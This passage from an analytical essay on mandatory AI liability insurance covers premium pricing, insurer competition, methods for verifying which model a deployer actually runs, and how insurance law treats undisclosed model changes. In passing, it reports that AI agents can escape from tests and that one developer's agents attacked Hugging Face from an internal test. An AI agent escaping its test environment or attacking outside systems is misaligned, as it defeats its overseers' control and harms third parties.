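Suppose the dishwasher firm pays $20,000 in January for an expected 240,000 conversations. By the end of June it has had 120,000, so it owes $10,000 for the first half. On July 1 it switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes on the insurer's tests, and it has 180,000 conversations in the second half. At the old rate these would cost $15,000. If half as many mistakes lead to half as many claims, the insurer can cut the rate by 35 percent, because expected claims are 70 percent of the premium. The firm then owes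 $9,750 for the second half, and the insurer returns $250 of the $20,000.

If the new model made twice as many mistakes instead, the second half would cost $25,500, and the firm would owe another $15,500 at the end of the year. By then the price could no longer affect its choice of model. The insurer should therefore quote the new rate when the firm reports the change, and adjust at year-end only for the number of conversations.

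The correction would matter less for a frontier developer. If a new model doubled the chance of a full claim from 1 percent to 2 percent on July 1, the expected loss for the rest of the year would rise by $10 million, which is only 5 percent of the $200 million premium. The developer might willingly pay that to release the model sooner. The insurer would have more influence if it could refuse to cover the new model until it had finished assessing it.

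### Would competing insurers charge enough?

Weil argues that insurers can set a premium without knowing the precise probability of a catastrophe, as long as they are willing to provide coverage at that price. They can set a high price where there is little evidence. He expects competition to keep the price accurate for reasonably likely harms.

However, the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk usually wins the customer. Suppose the true chance of a full claim is 1 percent a year, and five insurers estimate it at 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 percent. The average estimate is correct, but the first insurer can offer the lowest price because it expects to pay $4 million a year in claims when it should expect $20 million. It may go many years without a claim that would reveal its mistake.

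Some insurers may even deliberately charge too little. Trout says that insurers entering a new market often sell small policies without much analysis, then wait to see what claims come in. A low price attracts more customers, and the data from their policies could later give the insurer an advantage. This is reasonable for policies like the dishwasher firm's, where a few bad guesses won't ruin the insurer. An insurer can't learn from experience this way if its first claim is for $2 billion. Trout finds that insurers facing new catastrophic risks typically leave the market instead.

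A careless insurer could undercut its competitors by much more if it held too little capital. An insurer that set aside $250 million for the developer's policy instead of $1 billion would save $75 million a year, but might be unable to pay most of a large claim. This is a reason to require a high financial rating, as Trout would. He would prefer a single insurer for all frontier developers, which would also have no competitor to undercut it.

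An insurer that can't tell which companies are safer can still require precautions. Trout suggests that insurers could refuse to cover an AI company until it adopted certain defenses against hidden instructions, much as cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication. The insurer wouldn't need to know how much a defense reduces the risk, though if it guessed wrong, its customers would pay for something useless.

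### How insurers have done with new risks

Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, nuclear reactors before any had melted down, and cyberattacks while still collecting data. These examples show that insurers will sometimes sell cover without much data, but not that they priced it correctly.

The nuclear example also supports a weaker conclusion than Weil's. Insurers formed their pool with the government's help, and the business has since been profitable. They have also kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests they have grown more confident in their prices. But Trout notes that the most they will cover has not risen substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. A new AI insurer might likewise learn to price its first few hundred million dollars of cover well and still be unwilling to offer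 $2 billion.

Trout reports that two large cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio for the year was 32.4 percent. Among the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about one in twenty paid out more than it collected between 2015 and 2017, and those usually recovered within a year or two. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums afterward.

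These results show that insurers charged enough in total, but not that they charged each customer the right amount. Trout accepts this and adds that insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes or setting low limits for them. A mandate that barred such exclusions would remove that protection. The ratio for cyber policies also omits any cyberattack losses paid under other kinds of policy.

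Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the insurers' failure to anticipate ransomware. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure computers, and notes that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. On either account, the insurers failed to foresee how attacks would change.

Insurers that sold business interruption cover, which pays for income a firm loses when it has to close, were also unprepared for the pandemic. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. Life insurers did fairly well because they had used data from past epidemics to plan for a year with many extra deaths.

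Insurers did worse at pricing terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many withdrew the cover, and at Chicago's O'Hare Airport the premium for each dollar of it rose more than 275-fold.

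Trout concludes that insurers price known risks fairly well, even when they are unsure of the odds, but do badly with risks they haven't thought of. He adds that governments and markets failed to foresee those risks too. The distinction is useful but easier to draw after the event. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 but didn't foresee how large an attack could be. They also know that AI agents can escape from tests, but they may not have a good idea of the worst an escaped agent could do.

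Silent AI cover is much like terrorism cover before 2001. After one very large claim, insurers could withdraw it or raise their prices just as suddenly. Under a mandate, developers and deployers that couldn't replace their cover would then have to stop operating.

Insurers could reduce this danger by looking for new threats before they cause losses. Trout suggests that a mandate could require this, perhaps in partnership with the government. He gives the example of the Y2K bug, a software flaw that people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. After years of alarming stories, insurers excluded such losses and pressed their customers to fix their software. If the law didn't allow an AI insurer to exclude a newly discovered threat, the insurer would have to press its customers to address it, or charge more.

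## How can anyone check that the insured system is the one running?

The dishwasher firm's schedule lists one named version of a model. Suppose a customer's apartment floods in July after the agent gives him bad advice. The firm thinks its agent was running the listed version, but it rents the model from a supplier and has never seen the weights. It knows for certain only the name it put in its requests. A frontier developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can check much more and prove more to its insurer, although it can still be wrong about what it is running.

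### A change that nobody chose

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. On August 5, about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, ones set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

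The share depended on where customers bought the model. It peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Two firms could therefore have listed the same model in their policies and faced different risks.

Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault, which came from a compiler (software that translates code for a chip), sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

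Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The dishwasher firm's monthly test would probably have missed the routing fault too. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, about four of the 500 questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the agent got all four wrong, a score of 495 would have fallen only to 491, which still passes. Checking the weights might not have helped either, since Anthropic blames the fault on infrastructure alone.

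### When the developer holds the weights

#### Hashes and signed logs

The cheapest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. In January the developer could give its insurer hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the server settings. If the hashes are the same in July, so are the files. Hashing costs almost nothing, and it gives away no trade secrets because nobody can work backward from a hash to the file.

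However, a hash identifies a file in storage and doesn't show that any server was using it. A new hash also doesn't show whether a change was important or trivial. Many companies round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization. The rounded model gets a new hash whether or not its answers are noticeably different.

The developer can also keep a signed log of changes to the system. For each change, it writes an entry containing the time, the new hashes and the hash of the previous entry, then signs the entry with a secret key. If someone later alters an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the next entry. Because the developer holds the key, it could still rewrite the whole log after an accident, so it should send the latest hash to its insurer every day.

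The log can't show a change the developer left out, and it may not show which change caused the damage. Anthropic knew about its server change of August 29, and complaints rose sharply that day, but the company didn't immediately connect the two.

#### Hardware attestation

Attestation connects the hashes to a particular machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a signed measurement of the software that the hardware loaded at launch. For an AI server, it could work roughly like this:

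1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads.
3. That software calculates hashes of the weights and settings before using them.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes.
5. The insurer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the hashes with those the developer gave it in January.

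According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report from an NVIDIA chip identifies the chip's firmware and driver, so an insurer can't learn anything about the model from it. The third step therefore requires someone to write server software that measures the weights, and the insurer has to be able to inspect that software.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a version in which the server also signs each answer with a key tied to the report. After an accident, an investigator could use the signature to tell which configuration had produced the harmful answer.

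The computing overhead is modest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without this protection. The protected server produced about 3 percent less text per second when handling 64 requests at once, and 15 percent less when handling a single request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports almost no slowdown for a model with 70 billion weights, and *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for one complete attestation. The engineering is harder. Ristea and Mavroudis say that doing this at commercial scale would need a key management system that AI companies don't yet have.

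Attestation is also vulnerable to physical attacks, which matters more to insurers than to most users. Cloud customers mainly want protection from snooping software, but an insurer wants evidence about a developer that may have the chips in its own building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the makers of these systems have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), though its successor encrypts both.

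Signed answers could have exposed Anthropic's routing fault, because some would have included an attestation report from a differently configured server. They wouldn't have exposed the compiler fault, because those servers were running the code Anthropic had deployed, and attestation shows only that the intended software is running, not that it is free of mistakes.

It also covers only the machines a developer chooses to attest. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, so an insurer would have learned nothing about them even if OpenAI had attested every server behind its public products. The report describes what a server loaded at launch, so it omits the messages and documents an agent reads later.

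#### Proofs of computation

A developer could instead prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. It first commits to the weights by publishing a hash of them. For each answer, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the insurer check the calculation without seeing the weights. The insurer doesn't have to trust a chip or the people with access to it.

The insurer still has to check that the proof refers to the right hash. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that such a proof certifies only that some set of private weights produces the output.

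The main obstacle is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which is far smaller than any frontier model. Even if each of the dishwasher firm's 240,000 yearly conversations needed only one proof, a year's proofs would take nearly three years on one machine. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds to commit to a run and about 12 milliseconds to verify it, but it reveals only the values along a path through the network, so it is closer to a spot check than a proof of the whole calculation.

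Even a complete proof would cover only the model's calculation. It wouldn't show that the manual was correct, that the filters were on or that the agent had permission to issue a refund.

### When the deployer rents the model

The dishwasher firm can hash its own prompt, manuals and harness, and keep a signed log of changes to them. To check the model, the firm depends on what the supplier will disclose.

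#### Names and dated versions

Suppliers often sell a model under both an alias and a dated name. They can switch an alias, such as "gpt-4o", to a different version at any time. A dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", is supposed to keep referring to the same version, so it is the one to put in a policy.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested how consistently a dated model name refers to one configuration. OpenAI returned a code called system_fingerprint with some answers, and described it as identifying the configuration that handled the request. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings, and collected 69,600 of these codes across six model names. OpenAI returned between 37 and 163 different codes for each of the four dated names. No code accounted for more than 19 percent of the answers under any name.

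A new code doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI changed the weights. It could reflect different hardware or a small software update, and OpenAI has never published exactly what the code means. But if an insurer treated every new code as a new system, the insured one would hardly ever count as running. OpenAI has also deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface, so deployers are losing even this clue.

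#### Testing the answers

Without attestation from the supplier, the firm or its insurer can only study what the model writes. Suppose they ask the insured model 100 times in January to pick a number from 1 to 10, and it picks 7 60 times. When they repeat the test in July, the agent's model picks 7 only 35 times. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so something has probably changed.

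In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind for longer answers. They had each model continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles about ten times each and measured how closely the continuations matched, position by position. In simulations, the test typically caught about 77 percent of changes such as quantization. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses where software sends requests to a model) at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model's answers would.

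Each audit cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang had co-founded that company, and says the researchers didn't tell any of the nine companies about the work before publishing it.

Cai and colleagues then looked for ways around such tests. Programs they trained to tell quantized models from the originals by their writing did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues' test also did no better than chance when a supplier sent only a fifth of requests to a quantized model. A supplier could also recognize common test questions and send only those to the real model.

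The most worrying results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints at three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity. The official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, while the resold versions answered about 37 percent correctly. These results are little evidence about models bought directly from Google or OpenAI. But a small firm's software contractor might use a reseller to save money, and the firm might not find out until an insurer tested its agent.

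Zhang and colleagues also checked their methods on six endpoints whose real models they knew. LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to a few carefully chosen questions, wrongly reported a substitution 3 percent of the time and missed a real one 5 percent of the time. The test from Gao and colleagues had a similar false-alarm rate but missed 19 percent of substitutions.

Error rates this low can still mislead an insurer. Suppose it runs LLMmap once on each of 1,000 customers, ten of whom are using the wrong model. The test should catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 30 of the other 990, so roughly three in four alarms would be false. An alarm therefore justifies questioning the customer but is weak grounds for refusing a claim.

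Newer tests reportedly do better. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons with no substitution. Sixteen comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate above 10 percent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses simple multiple-choice questions, much like the one about numbers above. An audit takes 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the models priced. The paper reports high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models.

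One test for checking which model is answering sometimes rejected the right model because someone had changed its settings. Such rejections are a nuisance for a buyer who only wants to identify the model. An insurer also wants to know about changed settings, but the test can't show whether a new model, a new prompt or a new tool caused the rejection. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish changed settings from occasional substitution of another model. It relies on the idea that a change of settings shifts all of a model's answers a little, while occasional substitution produces a few answers very unlike the claimed model's.

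Most of these tests compare a model with a trusted copy, which is hard to find when the supplier is the only source. The dishwasher firm can instead compare the model with its own past behavior. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely next words are almost equally probable. Even a very small change in the weights can change which word the model produces on these prompts. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and estimated that it cost a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. An insurer could run this check every day and repeat the 500-question test whenever it detected a change, since the check can't show whether a change is dangerous.

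A supplier could still cheat by tuning its model to answer the test questions as before, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that no set of questions can rule this out. They suggest hiding the questions among ordinary traffic, which would be easy for an insurer that can pose as a customer.

### Tracing one answer

Checks passed on June 30 and July 31 don't show what the agent was running on July 14, and most claims will be about a single day.

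An investigator who repeats the conversation may get a different answer even from the same system, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If the agent gives the bad advice once in 50 attempts, ten repetitions will miss it 82 percent of the time. *DiFR* (2025) explains that reusing the original random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, makes the process nearly repeatable, but not exactly, because servers differ in their hardware and software. Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 prompts to several suppliers, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. The supplier may also have retired the version by the time anyone sues.

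Tracing is harder when a service automatically chooses a model for each request, as some do, perhaps using a cheap one for easy questions and a stronger one for the rest. A policy can allow for this by listing the router and every model it may choose, but the investigator still needs to know which model gave the harmful answer. Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, at least in simulations. Suppose they find that 10 percent of the dishwasher firm's conversations go to an unlisted model that makes five times as many mistakes. The chance that this model caused the flood is then about 36 percent, and more testing would not show which model handled that conversation.

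#### The record a claims investigator needs

Keeping a good record at the time takes much less work than any of these ways of finding out afterwards. An investigator looking into one harmful answer or action by the dishwasher firm's agent would need at least the following.

| What to keep | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The time, the conversation number and the supplier's request number | Which conversation was it, and where can the supplier find it? |
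| Everything the model received, including the system prompt, the customer's messages and passages from manuals | Was the advice the model's mistake or a misprint in the manual? |
| The dated version requested, and any version or configuration code that the supplier returned | Was it the listed model? |
| The randomness setting and the seed, if the supplier provides one | Can an expert repeat the answer? |
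| The model's original answer, each filter's decision and the text the customer saw | Did a filter fail, or remove a warning? |
| Each tool the agent used, its permissions at that moment and the result | What did the agent do, and could the firm have prevented it? |
| The name of any employee who approved the action, and what that person saw | Did anyone really check? |
| Hashes of the harness, filters and prompt, with the matching entry in the change log | What had the firm changed since January? |

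If each conversation took up 100 kilobytes, a year's records would fit on a cheap memory stick. The firm would have to keep them for as long as someone could still sue, which may be many years.

The record contains customers' private messages and the firm's prompts, so the insurer shouldn't receive it routinely. The firm can instead send a daily hash of it and hand over the relevant conversation only when there is a claim. If the firm had edited the conversation after the flood, the hash wouldn't match. If the configuration contains a supplier's trade secrets, an independent expert could examine it and report only whether it matched the policy.

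A frontier developer's record should also include the hash of the weights, the attestation report, the outside systems each agent could reach, and the messages agents sent one another. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, investigators would need a way to search those messages.

The dishwasher firm can't complete its record alone. If it had used Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, its files would have shown the correct model name on every request, even those that went to the wrong servers. Only the supplier could have known which server answered, so the supplier would have to record, under each request number, which server handled it and the hashes of what that server had loaded. A firm that spends $12,000 a year on a model has little power to demand this. A law that made the firm buy insurance would probably have to make its supplier keep these records too.

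## Who pays when the running system differs from the insured one?

If the supplier's records show that the dishwasher firm's agent was running an unlisted model when it gave the bad advice, the insurer may still have to pay for the flood. Under insurance law, that depends on when the mismatch arose, what the firm knew about it and, in some cases, whether the mismatch could have contributed to the loss. Most of these rules are for disputes between an insurer and its customer, so a result that is fair to both companies can leave the neighbor whose apartment flooded without compensation.

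### A wrong answer on the application

Under Britain's *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must give its insurer a "fair presentation" of the risk before the policy starts. It must disclose everything important that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask further questions. Its important statements of fact must be substantially correct, while its statements of belief need only be made in good faith.

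That difference matters to a firm that rents its model. If the dishwasher firm writes "our agent runs the November version", and the supplier has secretly replaced that version, the statement is false even if the firm wrote it honestly. The firm would be safer writing "we request the November version and believe we receive it".

A firm ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal, including information that other people hold. Searching its own files wouldn't reveal a secret replacement of the model. But some tests of a model's identity now cost less than a dollar, and if they become common, a court might expect the firm to have run one.

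The insurer has no remedy unless it can show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms if it had known the truth. If it can also show that the firm's breach was deliberate or reckless, it can refuse every claim and keep the premium. For other mistakes, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done:

- If it would have refused to cover the firm, it can cancel the policy from the start but must return the premium.
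- If it would have added an exclusion, it can treat the policy as containing that exclusion.
- If it would have charged more, it can pay a smaller share of the claim.

Share paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

Suppose the dishwasher firm honestly underestimates its traffic at 20,000 conversations a month and pays a $20,000 premium. The true figure is 30,000, for which the insurer would have charged $30,000. After the $400,000 flood, the insurer owes about $233,000, two-thirds of the $350,000 it would normally owe after the deductible. The firm must pay the remaining $167,000. This is fair between the two companies, because the firm paid for two-thirds of its cover. But the neighbor gets her full $400,000 only if the firm has the money.

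The Act also prevents insurers from using a policy clause to turn a business's answers into warranties. American buyers may have to negotiate similar protection. In his interview with Help Net Security, Halbreich advises them to ask for wording under which only knowing and material misstatements count, and which rules out rescission (canceling the whole policy as if it had never existed). A firm buying a $20,000 policy probably has too little bargaining power to get such wording.

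German courts have reached opposite results on similar answers to insurers' questions. Clyde & Co's *First cyber insurance case law in Germany* (2023) reports that a court in Tübingen ruled for a customer whose insurer had alleged wrong answers, an increase in risk and gross negligence. According to a presentation by Höld, a lawyer at BLD, the customer had wrongly answered yes to seven of the insurer's eight questions, including one about installing security updates promptly.

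The law firm GÖRG (2025) describes a timber wholesaler that lost all its cover after its head of IT answered such questions without checking. Lalani reports that a court in Kiel, apparently in the same dispute, dismissed a claim for about €500,000 because the insurer had validly set the contract aside for deceit. A manager who fills in a model's name from memory may therefore risk much more than one who checks and still gets it wrong.

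### A change during the policy year

The British duty of fair presentation applies before a policy starts and when the two sides agree to vary it. It doesn't require the firm to report that the supplier has replaced the agent's model partway through the policy, so the policy's terms matter more. In Germany, by contrast, a customer who learns that the risk has increased must tell the insurer without undue delay, according to CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany*. Otherwise, the insurer may cancel the policy, charge more or exclude the added risk.

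The German duty suits silent updates fairly well, because the firm doesn't have to report a change it hasn't noticed. But the firm still has to judge which changes increase the risk, unless its policy lists the ones to report.

A British policy can include a warranty, such as a promise that the agent's safety filters will stay on. Breaking a warranty used to end the insurer's liability under the contract, a rule whose effects Gurses (2018) calls draconian. Section 10 of the Act abolished that rule, so cover now stops only until the customer remedies the breach.

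Suppose the firm turns its filters off on May 1 and restores them on May 10. If the agent gives bad advice on May 12 that causes a hose to burst on May 20, the insurer has to pay. If the agent gave that advice on May 5, the insurer owes nothing for the same burst, because the loss is due to advice given during the breach.

Policies also contain conditions, such as a requirement to report certain changes within two days. Before the Act took effect, Pinsent Masons explained that an insurer could refuse a claim if the customer had broken a "condition precedent", which the customer must meet before the insurer owes anything. If the customer had broken an ordinary condition, the insurer could only seek damages, which were seldom worth much. A firm that reported a change on the third day could therefore lose its whole claim or almost nothing, depending on how a court classified the requirement.

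Section 11 helps policyholders who break a term meant to reduce a particular kind of loss. The insurer can't rely on the breach if the policyholder shows that it could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened, in the circumstances in which it happened. Suppose the dishwasher firm raises the agent's refund limit from $200 to $500 without permission, and a customer then causes a flood by following the agent's bad advice about a hose. The higher refund limit couldn't have made the flood more likely, so the insurer can't use it to refuse the claim.

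An unauthorized change of model is harder to excuse. Suppose the new model repeated a misprint from the manual. The old model would probably have repeated it too, but the firm has to show that the change could not have made the mistake more likely. If the old model would have avoided the mistake once in 50 conversations, the firm can't show this.

Section 11 also doesn't apply to a term "defining the risk as a whole", which the Act doesn't define. Gurses sees how to classify a policy's terms as the central question under section 11. A court could easily decide that the name of the insured model defines the whole risk. The firm would then lose its cover even for a flood that had nothing to do with the new model. Insurers can also opt out of sections 10 and 11 in business policies if the wording is clear and they draw the customer's attention to it beforehand.

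### When the insurer and its customer cancel the policy together

An American case shows that outsiders can lose all their protection. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from the insurer Travelers that began on April 4, 2022. ICS said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrative and other privileged access. Criminals attacked ICS with ransomware in May. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that it then investigated and found that ICS used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall and not for its server.

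Travelers asked a federal court in July to rescind the policy. The court did not have to decide the case, because ICS agreed to the rescission in August. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes their agreement that no cover would be available to "any person or entity" for past, present or future claims. Each side paid its own legal costs.

The reports mention no outside victims. But if the attackers had used ICS's server to break into a customer's computers, the customer would have lost any chance of being paid from the policy, even though it had no part in the application or the agreement.

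A compulsory scheme can't allow this. The neighbor below a leaking dishwasher doesn't know which model the firm listed, and she didn't choose the agent her upstairs neighbor consulted. If the firm and its insurer could agree after the flood that the policy had never existed, the legal duty to insure would not have protected her. A mandate must therefore give victims a right to payment that doesn't depend on the firm's answers or on the version it was running.

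### Paying the victim first

#### Trucks that aren't on the policy

American trucking law solved a similar problem. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts in *Carolina Casualty Insurance Company v. Yeates* (2009) that trucking companies sometimes used leased or borrowed vehicles to avoid responsibility for accidents. A company could also forget to list a truck on its policy. Most interstate trucking companies now attach a federal form called the MCS-90 to their insurance policies.

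The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Endorsement for Motor Carrier Policies of Insurance for Public Liability* (2024) requires the insurer to pay any final judgment against a motor carrier for negligence "regardless of whether or not each motor vehicle is specifically described in the policy". The insurer must pay the victim even if the carrier broke the policy's terms or went bankrupt. Those terms still apply between the insurer and the carrier, so the carrier must repay whatever the insurer would not otherwise have owed.

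The form identifies the insured by company, not by truck. The federal rule *§ 387.15 Forms*, available online in the eCFR, requires it to carry the trucking company's exact name. A similar form for AI could promise to pay for harm caused by any system the named firm operated. The list of models would then affect only what the firm and its insurer owed each other, and the neighbor would not need to know which version had answered.

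The protection excludes the company's employees and cargo, and covers only injury, property damage and environmental restoration. An AI law that copied this wording would not protect someone whose money an AI agent sent to the wrong account. The required amount is $750,000 for ordinary goods and up to $5 million for the most dangerous. These figures date from January 1, 1985, according to the form, which is a good reason to include a way to update any dollar limit in an AI law.

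The *Yeates* case shows that the insurer guarantees only the legal minimum. In 2003, a Bingham Livestock truck hit a car and severely injured Tymer Yeates. State Farm insured the truck and paid its $750,000 limit. Bingham also had a Carolina Casualty policy that didn't cover the truck but included an MCS-90 endorsement for up to $1 million. The Tenth Circuit held that Carolina Casualty owed nothing because State Farm had already paid the federal minimum.

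The court compared the MCS-90 to a surety, which pays a debt when the person who owes it doesn't. Treating it this way avoids making two insurers pay the same minimum. If a deployer and its supplier both had compulsory AI cover, a similar rule could make the pay-first promise in the deployer's policy apply only where the supplier's policy fell short. The victim would still have to win a judgment first, which could take years.

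#### Cars with altered software

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals directly with software. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to the people injured, who don't have to prove negligence. The policy can exclude or limit this liability only as section 4 allows.

Section 4 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, allows exclusions for accidents that result directly from a software alteration that the policy prohibits and that the insured person made or knew about. It also allows exclusions for accidents that result directly from a failure to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

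These exclusions apply only to injuries and damage suffered by insured people. Suppose a man installs prohibited software that makes his car brake late, and the car hits a cyclist. The insurer must pay the cyclist. It can then recover the money from the man as far as the policy allows, and can refuse to pay for his injuries. If his daughter is also insured to use the car and is hurt in the back seat, the insurer must pay her unless she knew about the software.

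The law firm Mills & Reeve criticized the definition of a safety-critical update when the Act was still a bill. An update is safety-critical if using the car without it would be unsafe, but an owner can't recognize such an update from that definition. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring suppliers to label safety-critical updates. It should also ensure that a rule against delaying an update doesn't conflict with a rule against installing it before the insurer approves.

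The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has since amended the rules around section 4. The insurer's liability would depend on whether an insured person was using an authorized vehicle, instead of whether the vehicle itself was insured. Section 4 would still treat software the same way. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau (2025) reported that these provisions had not yet taken effect. The Act also extends the crime of tampering with a vehicle to its software.

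The 2018 Act suits silent replacements better than the MCS-90 does. A trucking company can find out which trucks it operates, so it seems reasonable to make it repay the insurer for claims involving an unlisted truck. The dishwasher firm may have no way to discover that its supplier has changed the model. A strict duty to repay could bankrupt the firm for a change it didn't make and couldn't have prevented. An AI law could copy the MCS-90's promise to pay for anything the named firm operates, but let the insurer recover the money only from a firm that knew or should have known about the change.

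### One silent replacement under three policies

Suppose a law requires the dishwasher firm to hold $5 million of cover, for which it pays $100,000 a year. In June the supplier replaces the agent's model without changing its dated name or telling anyone. The new model makes twice as many mistakes. It tells a customer on the top floor that his hose doesn't need a clamp, and the leak starts an electrical fire that causes $5 million of damage. The neighbors win a judgment for that amount, but the firm has only $1 million. (This ignores deductibles and legal costs.)

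The firm might have one of three policies. A named-model policy covers only the listed version. A reduced-payment policy covers the agent whichever model it runs, but uses the British formula to reduce the payment if the model is unlisted. It pays nothing if the firm hid the change, but changes that couldn't have increased the risk of the loss don't affect the payment. A pay-first policy always pays the neighbors, but the insurer can then recover the money from the firm if the firm knew or should have known about a change that caused the loss.

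If expected claims make up 70 percent of the premium, the insurer would have charged $170,000 for the new model. The firm paid $100,000, or about 59 percent of that, so the reduced-payment policy pays $2.9 million. The table shows what happens under each policy, including the $1 million the neighbors could get from the firm itself.

| Situation | Named-model policy | Reduced-payment policy | Pay-first policy |
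|---|---|---|---|
| The firm didn't know about the replacement | Insurer pays nothing; neighbors get $1 million | Insurer pays $2.9 million; neighbors get $3.9 million | Neighbors get $5 million; firm repays nothing |
| The firm knew and kept quiet | Insurer pays nothing; neighbors get $1 million | Insurer pays nothing; neighbors get $1 million | Neighbors get $5 million; firm repays $1 million |
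| The supplier replaced only a separate model that handles refunds | Insurer may pay nothing; neighbors may get only $1 million | Insurer pays $5 million | Neighbors get $5 million; firm repays nothing |

In the last situation, the listed model gave the bad advice. The named-model policy might still pay nothing, because the schedule describes the whole agent and part of the agent has changed. The firm could rely on section 11 only if a court decided that the schedule didn't define the risk as a whole.

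The supplier made the replacement but pays none of these amounts. The dishwasher firm can recover little from it if the contract caps the supplier's liability at the $12,000 the firm paid in the past year. Section 5 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* suggests a way around this. Once the amount owed to the victim is settled, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer instead.

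Under a similar rule for AI, the insurer could use the neighbors' claim against the supplier instead of the firm's much weaker one. The neighbors never agreed to the $12,000 cap, so it shouldn't limit what the insurer can recover. If a court found that the supplier was negligent in replacing the model without warning, the supplier could owe the insurer up to $5 million. But courts haven't settled when a model's supplier owes anything to strangers, so the insurer might have to bear the loss itself.

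### Does paying first reward careless firms?

A firm has less reason to describe its system accurately if its insurer has to pay anyway. The insurer's right to recover the money from the firm is meant to counter this, but the insurer can recover only what the firm can pay.

Suppose the dishwasher firm learns about the replacement and considers not reporting it. The new model has a 2.8 percent chance each year of causing the $5 million fire, up from 1.4 percent for the old one, so reporting the change would add $70,000 a year to the premium. If the firm hides the change, it expects to lose 2.8 percent of its $1 million, or $28,000 a year. Hiding the change therefore saves the firm money on average, which seems to support the objection.

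But refusing to pay the neighbors wouldn't deter the firm any more than paying them would. The firm would lose its $1 million to the neighbors under the named-model policy or to the insurer under the pay-first policy, so its expected loss is $28,000 under both. The only difference is whether the neighbors or the insurer bear the remaining $4 million.

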